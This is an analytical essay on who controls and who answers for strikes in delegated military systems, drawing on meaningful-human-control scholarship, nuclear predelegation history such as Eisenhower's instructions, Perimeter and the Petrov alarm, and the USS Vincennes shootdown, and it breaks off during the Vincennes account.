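# Operational control and political responsibility in delegated military systems

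## Who can change a strike and who answers for it

In a delegated military system, the person who authorises an attack does not carry it out and may know little about it when it happens. A commander may write orders for subordinates to follow months later, when nobody can reach the commander. A crew may set a missile battery to fire on whatever matches a stored profile. Both are cases of delegated execution, in which people or machines act under conditions someone authorised beforehand, without a new decision each time. A decision-support system delegates less, at least formally, because the software finds, ranks or recommends targets but a person still orders the attack.

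In an invented strike of this last sort, an officer sits in an operations room on a night of heavy fighting. The software shows her a two-storey house labelled "command post" with a score of 87 out of 100, and thirty more recommendations are queued behind it. She looks at the overhead picture, sees a roof and a parked van, and presses "approve" eleven seconds after the house appeared. Four minutes later a missile destroys the house, which was a dental practice with patients inside. The software had matched the van to a record that was two years out of date.

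The operator could have stopped the strike by pressing the other key. But she had very little power to prevent the mistake, because she had no information that distinguished this house from the forty she had approved earlier that night. Refusing strikes at random would have spared the same proportion of command posts as of civilian homes. Who answers for the deaths is a separate question, and the record clearly identifies her, since the log contains her name, her rank and the time to the second.

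*When Decapitation No Longer Matters*, a January 2026 working paper by Shaoyuan Wu, distinguishes operational control from political attribution. Wu defines operational control as an actor's ability to make a meaningful difference to the outcome at the moment of execution. Political attribution means assigning responsibility for the outcome to identifiable agents, which a state needs for legitimacy, accountability and a coherent story about what it did. Wu argues that keeping a human in the loop mainly serves attribution, since it keeps "a locus for blame, justification, and post hoc explanation" even where the human has almost no influence on events.

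Wu, the paper's only author, offers no data and calls the argument "structural rather than empirical", but the definitions are still usable. The thesis is a conjecture that Wu develops for an extreme case, nuclear retaliation under orders given in advance. Even if it holds for a leader with minutes to answer a nuclear attack, it may not hold for an officer in a targeting cell, whose superiors could perhaps have chosen to give her an hour.

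The word "moment" is also a problem in the definition of control. Whoever decided that a score of 87 was high enough to show to an officer had a large influence on what happened to the dental practice, weeks before the strike. Wu accepts this and holds that control moves to an earlier stage, the design of thresholds and authorisation rules. An officer can therefore lack operational control over a strike that other people did much to shape.

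### Earlier versions of the distinction

Lawyers and philosophers had been distinguishing control from responsibility for some years in the debate on autonomous weapons, mostly under the heading of "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase to a 2013 report by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, and find that it still has no universally accepted definition and no place in international humanitarian law. Roughly, it is the demand that people understand a weapon, and can influence it, well enough to be properly responsible for what it does. The link between control and responsibility is deliberate. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes the term as an attempt to pick out the kind of control that avoids "responsibility gaps", situations in which no moral agent is responsible. If this is right,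 naming someone who lacked control is a defective answer to the question of responsibility, though for Wu it is the usual one.

*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) gives the human three roles. As "fail-safe actor", the human keeps a malfunctioning weapon from striking civilians or doing excessive damage. As "accountability attractor", the human secures the legal conditions for convicting someone if the weapon's behaviour breaks the law. As "moral agency enactor", the human ensures that a moral agent, not an artefact, makes life-and-death decisions. Amoroso and Tamburrini want the human to fill all three roles in every case.

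Their reasoning about the accountability attractor bears directly on Wu's thesis because it makes attribution depend on control. Suppose a weapon attacks civilians after a bizarre error of perception. Criminal law generally requires intent or knowledge. The commander replies that nobody could have foreseen the error. The operator, the manufacturer, the programmers and the people who reviewed the weapon each point to their own small part, and each defence may well succeed. If they all do, nobody is guilty of an act that would have been a war crime had a soldier chosen it. On this view, a person named in a log may be blamed without being liable. A prosecutor could quickly identify the officer in the invented strike and still be unable to show that she knew or intended anything criminal.

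Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. They borrow a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. To pass, the system must be such that it would register children at the target if they were present and register none if they were not. An image classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background fails this test even when its answers are right, because it would label a husky in the snow a wolf. The software in the invented strike also fails, because it relied on the van.

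Tracing requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person, anywhere from design to use, who is in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver was in no state to choose at the time of the crash but was responsible for the earlier choice to drink.

Tracing requires more than attribution, so tracking and tracing should not be read as control and attribution. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that tracing is "much more" than a way of finding someone to blame afterwards, since it requires people who are able and motivated to prevent the bad outcome. In a case they describe where tracing fails, the programmers know the machine's limits but assume that commanders will see to its proper use, while the commanders accept that its use is their responsibility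 but overrate the machine. An inquiry could easily name a commander, yet nobody satisfies the tracing condition. A system may therefore have assignability, meaning that one can name someone as responsible whether or not a punishment ever follows, without meeting the much stronger condition of tracing.

They also argue that a person can control an outcome, in the sense that matters morally, from far away and well beforehand, provided that the weapon then behaves as that person had reason to expect. They therefore disagree with anyone who thinks control has to happen at the last minute, but they doubt that commanders currently know enough about such weapons to control outcomes in advance.

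### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases where someone is still held responsible, but that person had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's two main cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Other valves that should have let emergency water through had been closed since a test two days before, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the pumps that would have helped.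 Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident primarily to human error. The filter problem that started the accident was weeks old by then, and the plant's managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

The other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot returned control to the crew, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The aircraft stalled, and the angle between its wings and the oncoming air became so steep that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning resumed. American news outlets led with the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that these sensors iced up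 and had begun to replace them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

Elish grants that the operators made both accidents worse, but argues that they received a disproportionate share of the blame and that early press coverage fixed that share. Not every automated system has a crumple zone. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers blamed the computer. By the time the story came out, months of inquiry had already put the fault with the manufacturer. Elish's evidence also has limits for military use, because she studies perceptions of blame, largely American ones, in a few civilian accidents and leaves legal liability aside.

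The operators at Three Mile Island changed the outcome for the worse because they lacked what they needed to improve it. People can easily have causal influence without having control. A definition of operational control that required only causal influence would count the officer with her two keys as fully in charge.

### What control at the moment of attack requires

The usual terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe the role engineers have given a person in a system. The easiest way to tell them apart is by what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until someone approves. With a human on the loop, the attack goes ahead unless someone stops it. With a human out of the loop, the attack goes ahead and nobody has any further role once the weapon is active.

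Amoroso and Tamburrini use a finer scale, adapted from Noel Sharkey, in which three of the five levels count as "in the loop": a person finds the target and starts the attack, a person chooses among several targets suggested by a program, or a program selects the target and a person must approve it. The invented officer is in the third position. The phrase therefore covers both a sniper and someone who works through a queue of targets selected by a program. They would accept a human on the loop only for weapons that defend against incoming objects such as shells and missiles. For other weapons, they expect machine speed to reduce supervision to a formality. They add that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, gets worse when a person's only role is to override.

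They also tell a story that counts against Wu. An early version of the British Brimstone missile searched for targets by itself inside a box that an operator had marked out. That mode did not fit the rules of engagement for the campaign in Afghanistan, and the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modification that would let a person pick the target with a laser. If a human in the loop were worth having only for the name, a signature on the box would have done just as well and cost less. (A defender of Wu could answer that rules of engagement are partly about legitimacy too. But the modification did move the choice of target from the missile to a person.)

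The way a system is wired determines who has to act, but not whether the action can do any good. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz lists the requirements that writers on the subject usually set: a conscious and informed decision, adequate information about the target, the system and the setting, a predictable and tested machine, trained operators, and the possibility of timely intervention. For the narrower question of control at the moment of attack, these requirements reduce to four conditions.

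1. *Time.* The person needs long enough, before the step that nobody can undo, to look at something besides the recommendation. Eleven seconds is enough to read a label.
2. *Information.* The person needs evidence that could show the recommendation to be wrong. A score and a label from the same software cannot do this, because they repeat its error. An hour of video with patients walking in and out could. Amoroso and Tamburrini ask designers to give operators an understandable account of why the machine proposes a target, which would help, provided that the account mentioned the age of the record.
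3. *Authority to refuse.* The person needs permission to say no, and needs it in practice. If the officer's superior expects a hundred approvals a night and asks for written reasons only when she refuses, she has the permission and a good reason never to use it.
4. *A stop that works.* The refusal or the recall has to reach the weapon while the weapon can still respond. A perfect judgment sent over a jammed radio link changes nothing.

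The failure of any one condition is enough to deprive an operator of control. According to Elish, the operators at Three Mile Island lacked both the information and the authority to fix the problem, while the pilots of Flight 447 had enough information but worked in a cockpit that made it very hard to act on.

Schwarz would say that even all four leave something out, because software that selects targets also determines which options the operator can approve or reject. One of her examples is ATLAS, an American programme to speed up targeting from ground vehicles. The machine presents a list of "objects of interest" and the operator chooses among them, never considering anything the machine left off. A list drawn up by human intelligence staff would also narrow the operator's choices, but Schwarz objects as well to the machine's speed and to the fact that even engineers cannot fully follow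 how a neural network arrives at its output. Her case rests on the philosophy of technology and on descriptions of programmes, without measurements of operators. It gives a reason to suspect that extra time alone would not restore control, but experiments are needed to find out how much it would restore.

### Three parts of attribution

Political attribution also needs to be divided. Wu lists stories of sovereign agency, legal and moral attribution, and domestic and international legitimacy together as purposes of having a human in the loop, but the human serves these purposes at different times.

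Legitimacy matters before anyone fires. A defence minister who tells parliament that a human approves every strike is already relying on the approving officer for legitimacy, and would be even if the software never made a mistake. Assignability matters after a strike, when somebody asks whose decision it was. Any sanctions, such as a conviction, dismissal, reprimand or lost promotion, come later still.

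A government can have any of these without the others. It can win support by promising human approval and then classify the log, so that the armed forces know the officer's name but the patients' families do not. Whether responsibility can be assigned therefore always depends on who is trying to assign it. The government can also publish the name without imposing a sanction. If it punishes the officer but not the people who loaded the outdated record, there is a sanction, but the officer is also a crumple zone, taking the blame for their error. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the idea that state compensation for the families can replace individual criminal responsibility, because compensation repairs harm and criminal responsibility punishes. The doctrine of command responsibility, which holds commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent or punish, can extend liability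 to the officer's superiors, but only where its own conditions are met.

The claim that a human in the loop preserves responsibility is strongest for assignability, because an approval button almost automatically links each strike to a named person. The claim is far weaker for sanctions, because a long run of strikes could have names in the log without anyone being penalized.

### A thousand approvals

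A small calculation with invented numbers shows how far control and assignability can diverge. None of the writers above proposes this calculation.

Suppose that N recommendations pass through the approval step, and that each leaves a record with a reviewer's name on it. A share e of the recommendations is wrong. The reviewer detects a wrong one in time with probability d, and a stop then takes effect with probability s. The expected number of errors that the reviewer prevents is

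N × e × d × s.

Time and information mostly determine d. Authority to refuse and a working stop mostly determine s. With N = 1,000, e = 0.1 and s = 0.9, two reviewers who differ only in d produce these results:

| | Attentive reviewer (d = 0.6) | Hurried reviewer (d = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 100 |
| Errors prevented | 54 | 4.5 |
| Errors that go through | 46 | 95.5 |
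| Approval records with a name | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The attentive reviewer prevents twelve times as many errors. The bottom row stays the same, and would stay the same even if d were zero. An outsider who sees only that a named person approved every strike learns nothing about d.

The model treats all errors as equally bad, though one strike may hit a parked lorry and another a full waiting room. It also holds d constant, though reviewers presumably catch fewer errors when they are tired at the end of a shift.

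The measure also ignores correct attacks that a reviewer wrongly stops, so it makes overly cautious reviewers look better than they are. A reviewer who refused every recommendation would have a d of 1 and would prevent 90 of the 100 errors, but would also stop 810 of the 900 correct attacks. No armed force would keep such a reviewer, so a measure of control has to count both the errors prevented and the correct attacks stopped.

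Finally, the model begins at the approval, so it omits any influence people have before then. Suppose someone raises the score that a house must reach before it appears on a screen, and this halves the error rate to 0.05, though some real command posts would probably never appear as a result. For the same number of recommendations, the hurried reviewer then faces 50 errors, prevents 2.25 of them and lets 47.75 through. That is nearly as good as the attentive reviewer's result at the old setting. The part played by the person who raised the score would not appear in the approval log, which lists reviewers.

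## Nuclear retaliation ordered in advance

Someone who sets a threshold months before an attack can do more to change its outcome than someone who checks a screen during it. Wu bases an account of nuclear deterrence on this point. A state that strikes first hopes to suffer less retaliation, and Wu argues that physical damage reduces retaliation only by interfering with somebody's decision to retaliate. Killing the leaders, which strategists call decapitation, interferes most directly. Wu therefore considers decapitation necessary for a first strike to make sense, even when the attacker also bombs missile fields and power stations.

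The defending state's leaders can remove this option by deciding, before any crisis, what counts as an attack, who or what may respond, and how. Its forces respond once those conditions hold, whether or not the leaders are alive. In Wu's terms, the leaders have delegated the execution but kept the decision, which they made earlier. If the attacker expects roughly the same retaliation either way, it gains nothing by killing the leaders, which Wu calls "decapitation irrelevance". The term still applies if the response would be slower or weaker, as long as the attacker is confident it will come.

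Wu argues that the people who remain in such a system have little left to decide. In a nuclear crisis they have only minutes and poor information, and they mostly follow protocol, so what looks like a judgment is usually an earlier choice being carried out. They are there mainly so that the decision can be attributed to someone, while responsibility moves to the people who designed the thresholds and authorisation rules. Wu expects that responsibility to mean little after a nuclear exchange, when it becomes "symbolic, historical, or archival".

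Critics object that a person at the last step insures everyone against a false alarm. Wu calls this the "insurance fallacy", arguing that human intervention has always been inconsistent and that states built automatic and semi-automatic responses because they did not trust people to act under existential threat. An adversary may also be more willing to threaten and bluff if someone can stop the response at the last minute. Wu expects designers to choose narrow, conservative triggers when nobody can easily interrupt the response, making crises less likely to set it off.

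Wu's argument applies only if the defender can retaliate on a scale that matters to the attacker and can set up procedures that work without one leader's approval at the time. The attacker must also be unable to verify that it has destroyed everything that could fire back. The conclusion is only about whether striking first reduces the attacker's risk, not whether a war is permissible or likely. Delegation ranges from a human veto in nearly all conditions to a response that runs without human involvement. Some arrangements fall in between and take effect only after the leaders are dead or communications have failed.

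Wu claims that last-minute discretion is mostly an illusion, but also that decapitation used to be worth attempting. These claims are hard to reconcile, because an adversary gains little by threatening or killing the person who holds that discretion unless the person can change the outcome at the moment of retaliation. Wu could answer that the adversary only has to believe that the person has discretion. But then the claim that the human is there mainly for attribution is plausible only where a state has already delegated the response, and states differ a good deal in how much they delegate.

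### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

President Dwight Eisenhower gave advance approval for the use of nuclear weapons in air defence in the mid-1950s and a broader authorisation in May 1957. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) contains the instructions that put the broader authorisation into effect. They allowed a few senior commanders, including the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or no means to reach the president. The instructions covered a nuclear attack on the United States and a major assault on large American forces abroad. They did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional assaults, so a conventional Soviet invasion that overwhelmed American troops in West Germany could have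 met the conditions.

Eisenhower was careful about the wording. At a meeting in June 1958 he objected that giving the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he tightened the language so that nobody would assume the authority by accident or on bad information. He wanted a senior Pentagon official to meet the commanders and make sure they understood the instructions the same way. The authority lasted only until a commander could reach the president or a successor. Eisenhower was exercising the control by design that Wu describes.

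His commanders would still have had choices. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* reproduces, with heavy cuts, the orders that the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave one of them. He had to try all available means of communication and establish that communication was impossible before he could assume that the United States had been attacked. He would then have had the authority and the weapons to retaliate, and the loss of communication would have been a large part of his evidence of an attack. He also had to tell his bomber crews that a recall might reach them before they arrived over their targets, so the strike could still be stopped during the flight, whereas a ballistic missile cannot be recalled after launch.

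*Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, written for President Lyndon Johnson in September 1964, summarised the instructions for four emergencies. Against a nuclear attack from air or space, or an imminent missile attack from the sea, commanders could fire at military targets in the air or at sea without calling the president if the delay would prevent them from stopping the attack. Before retaliating for a nuclear attack on the United States, or responding to a major assault on American forces overseas, they had to make every effort to reach him. Commanders therefore had the most latitude where Eisenhower had thought a mistake would matter least, because the weapons would hit only military forces.

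There was an election that autumn. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, had been talking about delegated nuclear authority, and Johnson replied in a speech in Seattle that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy thought this inaccurate and open "to the charge of deception", and preferred that Johnson acknowledge the special contingencies. Wu's thesis fits the episode well. Johnson gave voters one name, his own, while officers they had never heard of held authority to fire in an emergency. (The name was not exactly wrong, since Johnson had approved the instructions in March. He was answerable as their designer and had told the public he was the gatekeeper.)

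The same secrecy weakens Wu's case about deterrence. Eisenhower had wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, each certifying that he had shown them to nobody else. Historians first revealed the instructions' existence in the early 1980s. Unless Soviet intelligence had guessed that they existed, they could not have deterred Moscow from trying to kill a president.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. By 1964 the instructions had the code name "Furtherance". According to *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012), if the president died or disappeared during an attack, commanders were to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, whichever of the two had attacked and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. A living president could have spared China, because the main war plan had for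 some years let him withhold strikes on particular countries. Furtherance apparently gave commanders no such option. Bundy's summary had mentioned only the Soviet Union as the target of retaliation, so Johnson may not have learned from it that his own orders also required an attack on China.

The error remained until October 1968. At a meeting on the 14th, Johnson's advisers recommended letting commanders respond against one country without attacking the other, according to notes kept by the National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington. They also wanted the option of a limited response, and a conventional reply to a conventional attack. "This was dangerous," the national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told Johnson. Johnson approved the changes the next day.

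Wu predicts that people who design a response that is hard to interrupt will choose narrow triggers, but the triggers in "Furtherance" were very broad. They are a real example of the objection that fixing thresholds in advance also fixes their errors. Until 1968, a commander who followed orders after a stray Soviet missile had killed the president would have attacked China as well as the Soviet Union. Only the last-minute discretion that Wu discounts could have prevented this. But Wu can fairly point out that officials removed the error in peacetime, when they had more time and information than anyone would have had during an attack.

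It is not publicly known whether any pre-delegation survives. In 1998, the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited sources who said that some elements of it still existed.

### Ten minutes for a president

Under launch on warning, a state fires its missiles when its sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. The United States keeps this option open. The Japan Times (2017) gives the usual timetable, in which Russian land-based missiles would arrive in thirty minutes or less and the president would have at most ten minutes to decide whether to fire America's own. The ten-minute figure comes from Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear disarmament who once served as a launch control officer.

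In those minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the president would join an emergency conference with the secretary of defence, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers. He may ask for their advice but needs nobody's consent, and if he authorises a launch, they must transmit and implement the order. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* reports that the National Security Council adopted this principle of sole authority in 1948 and that the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024.

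The president has the authority to refuse, and his refusal prevents a launch because it needs his order. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that defenders of the system stress that nothing requires the president to launch on a warning, and that enough American forces would survive an attack for him to wait. In ten minutes, a president can ask whether radars confirm the satellite warning, but he can hardly find out whether the same fault has affected both. Wu is right about the pressure, but the president still has a very large influence on the outcome.

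Responsibility is also unusually easy to assign, since policy gives the decision to one person, the president. The military must carry out legal launch orders, so the crew in a launch centre takes part in the attack but has no authority to stop a lawful one. These officers are also in the loop in the engineers' sense, because the missile stays in its silo until they act, yet an inquiry would probably hold the president responsible rather than them. Adding people to a system does not necessarily add anyone who controls it or would be blamed for it.

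Much of the time pressure results from a choice made in advance. A president has ten minutes because planners want the option of firing land-based missiles before an attack can destroy them. If planners accepted the loss of those missiles and relied on the forces that would survive, the decision could wait until the warheads had landed or the warning had proved false.

### Perimeter and its duty crew

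Soviet planners did accept such losses. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs their launch procedure, mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. The planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it in favour of retaliating after an attack had arrived. In peacetime the equipment was physically unable to carry out a launch order. After a serious alarm, the top political and military leaders would hold a conference call, which probably had to include the general secretary, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order but did not itself order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even then, the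 leaders could decide not to respond.

A successful strike on Moscow would have broken this chain, so the Soviet Union built Perimeter, which used command rockets to transmit the launch order directly to individual missile silos. The preliminary command also authorised at least one reserve command post to issue that order itself. Its operators first had to confirm that nuclear explosions had occurred and that both the leadership and the central command post of the General Staff were gone.

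Accounts differ on how much the operators could decide. RAND, an American research institute, describes the system, popularly called "Dead Hand", as automated and able to launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. Podvig finds that Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s, which they would have switched on in a period of threat after notifying the adversary. The idea won too little support, and the system never operated in that mode. Somebody in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. Podvig's account is more credible because he relies on internal Soviet documents, though he grants that the crew's actual autonomy remains unknown.

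Perimeter resembles Wu's model more closely than anything the Americans are known to have built. Soviet leaders set the conditions for retaliation in advance, and killing those leaders would not have prevented it. If Podvig is right, though, a crew could have stopped the order from going out through its post by refusing to send it. The crew would also have known whether warheads were exploding on Soviet soil, which is far better evidence of an attack than a satellite alarm.

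Responsibility would have rested with the officials who sent the preliminary command, and by then they would have been dead. The crew members would have been the only living people in the chain who had made a choice, and almost nobody knew who they were. The state probably kept them at their post mainly so that a person could check the sensors, rather than to have somebody to blame, since the few survivors would have had other concerns.

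The rejected automatic mode would have come with a warning to the adversary. Without one, the system had the same defect as Eisenhower's instructions, and Podvig notes that Moscow never tried to explain the basic principles of its command procedures to Washington. Since 2020, however, Russia's published doctrine has mentioned the option of launching on reliable warning data, although Podvig suspects that the basic procedure has changed little.

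### Petrov and the alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites. A computer reported a missile launch from the United States, and a few minutes later several more, which changed the warning to "missile attack". His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A posthumous honor for the man who saved the world* (2018), standard procedure would have led him to report an attack, since the satellite appeared to be working. He told his superiors that the alarm was false, although he could not yet confirm this.

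He had reasons to doubt the warning. The visual picture from the satellite did not confirm the launches. A surprise attack seemed unlikely to him even in that tense autumn, and a real one would not have begun with five missiles. The satellite system had entered service only the previous December, and its operators knew that it produced false alarms. A commission later found that the software had misread the signal when sunlight reflected off the tops of clouds.

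Petrov had information that the computer's rules did not use, he had the standing to report his own assessment, and he was right. His career afterwards fits less well with the idea that attribution follows control, because an officer who wanted to avoid blame would have done better to agree with the computer. In an account held by the National Security Archive, he says that nobody would have objected if he had reported a strike. He reported a false alarm, and according to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, his superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him over his paperwork and reassigned him. Petrov believed that the faults in the system had embarrassed senior officers and scientists.

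Podvig thinks the danger was "somewhat exaggerated" in the popular account, in which Petrov prevented a nuclear war. The original alarm had apparently gone automatically to the General Staff, which received such alarms fairly often. Three command centres stood above Petrov's, and there is no evidence that any of them was ready to treat the warning as real. The leadership could at most have sent the preliminary command and waited for explosions, which would not have come. Petrov therefore controlled a report and had only a modest influence on whether anyone launched.

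If Podvig is right, the strongest safeguard that night was the decision made years earlier to wait for explosions before launching. This supports Wu's view that control lies mostly in design. But the Soviet design worked by giving people time to notice a mistake, whereas the delegated systems Wu has in mind would respond without allowing that time.

Wu's charge that human intervention is unreliable also has some merit. Some invented numbers show how much Petrov's judgment depended on the circumstances. Suppose that the chance of an American attack on an ordinary night is 1 in 100,000, that the satellites would certainly detect one, and that a false alarm occurs on 1 night in 1,000. The odds that an alarm is real are then 1 to 100. If only one real attack in twenty would start with so few missiles, while nearly all false alarms show so few, the odds fall to 1 to 2,000. In a severe crisis,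 where the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 100, the odds for the same alarm would start at 10 to 1 in favour of an attack, and the small number of missiles would lower them only to 1 to 2. An officer who reasoned as Petrov did would then face a one-in-three chance that the missiles were real.

Podvig's other cases are less famous but perhaps more useful, because they do not depend on one man. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. One obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. In January 1978 a commander showing a radar site to a visiting official ran a training programme without telling his superiors. The simulated attack from China set off a real alarm that reached the General Staff. The command centre of the early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes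 before the supposed impact. In March 1979 a system processed the track of an American missile used for calibration as if it were real. Neither the 1978 nor the 1979 alarm activated the launch procedure.

These cases make it harder to treat Petrov as a lucky exception, but they cannot be used to calculate a success rate. The Soviet record is fragmentary, and few people would have survived to record a failure that led to nuclear war. Podvig also finds that operators dismissed alarms partly because they knew the equipment was poor. A more reliable warning system would produce fewer false alarms, but operators would have less reason to doubt those that did occur.

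Even so, Wu needs to show more than that people are unreliable. Let f be the yearly chance that a false alarm satisfies the conditions for launch, d the chance that a person then catches it, and b the amount by which the possibility of human interruption raises the yearly chance of a deliberate attack. If a mistaken war and a deliberate one are equally bad, the person is worth having whenever

f × d > b.

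With f = 0.001 and d = 0.3, the person misses seven false alarms in ten. The arrangement still reduces the number of wars unless it adds more than 3 in 10,000 to the yearly risk of attack. The disagreement therefore depends largely on b, which represents how much human discretion tempts an adversary to attack. There is no obvious way to measure b, and Wu asserts that the temptation matters without estimating its size.

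### Promises of human control

Governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions, mostly in a sentence or two. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made a broader promise in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to people in Petrov's position as well as heads of government.

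In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress declared it national policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision. The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2023 bill, would have barred federal money for launches by autonomous systems without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it as a separate law.

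None of these commitments sets a minimum time for the decision, specifies what evidence the decision-maker must have, or protects an officer who refuses. Launch on warning satisfies the Lima statement, even if the president has four minutes and a single source of data. "Furtherance" in its original form would arguably satisfy it too, since a human commander would have given the order to attack China. A launch crew meets the American requirement of positive human action by turning its keys, even if it has no right to question a lawful order. The commitments do rule out the fully automatic mode that Soviet officials discussed in the 1980s.

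The conditions that the pledges omit depend on equipment and procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (January 2026) reported that the Pentagon was replacing many parts of its nuclear command network, which by one estimate comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. What a president could still change will depend more on how the new warning systems present their data and how quickly they require a response than on the wording of the pledges.

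## Air defence crews: the USS Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot batteries in 2003

Nobody has carried out an order for nuclear retaliation, so any account of what a launch crew could have changed is partly guesswork. Air defence crews also decide within minutes, and there are records of how some came to fire at the wrong aircraft. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner near the Strait of Hormuz. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, crews operating Patriot, an American land-based missile system, shot down a British attack jet and an American fighter.

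### How crews and computers divide the work

An air defence system has to detect an object, follow it, classify it, choose a weapon and fire. Radar and computers do the detecting and following almost without help, because they can join successive echoes into a track with a position, speed and height much faster than people can. Designers have more choice about whether a person or a computer classifies the track and gives the order to fire.

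Patriot crews can fire in a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop who approves each launch, or in an automatic mode, with a human on the loop who can only intervene. The automatic mode is for missiles that arrive too fast for people to handle one at a time. The Vincennes had both arrangements. Its captain turned a key to release the long-range missiles, while his crew had set one of the short-range guns to automatic and then put a hold on it.

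Crews and computers rely on identification friend or foe (IFF) to recognise friendly aircraft. A ship or battery sends out a radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code. Any aircraft can use Mode III codes, Mode II is for military aircraft, and Mode IV is encrypted so that only an ally should be able to answer correctly.

The crew of the Vincennes had to work out for themselves what type of aircraft Aegis, the ship's radar and computer system, was tracking. They had loaded some rules into the computer, including one that labelled very fast, high-flying tracks as assumed enemies, but the airliner did not set off any of the automatic alerts. Patriot's software classified tracks by type, comparing their flight profile and IFF response with stored criteria. A Patriot operator therefore saw the symbol for a missile before making any judgment about the track.

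### Seven minutes near the Strait of Hormuz

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, drew on the Vincennes's data tapes and testimony from the crew. The United States was then escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran–Iraq War, and small Iranian boats had been attacking merchant ships. On the morning of 3 July, some of these boats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The cruiser and the frigate Elmer Montgomery approached the boats and opened fire at 06:43 GMT. During the fight, the Vincennes entered Iranian waters.

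The crew had reasons to expect an air attack. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civilian aircraft shared, and intelligence had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked an American warship, the USS Stark.

Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai four minutes after the shooting started, with about 290 people on board. The table shows the data on the tapes alongside the crew's actions, with distances in nautical miles.

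| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away at 900 feet, answering in Mode III | An operator labelled the track "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The ship challenged an Iranian patrol aircraft to the west, which answered and promised to stay away |
| 06:49 | About 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The ship sent its first warning to the airliner |
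| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only Mode III | An operator announced a possible F-14, and a forward gun jammed |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship told its task force commander that it would fire at 20 miles |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain held his fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | A petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending, and the captain decided to fire |
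| 06:54 | Climbing from 12,370 to 13,500 feet | The captain turned the key at 06:54:05, the missiles left at 06:54:22 and the first hit at 06:54:43 |

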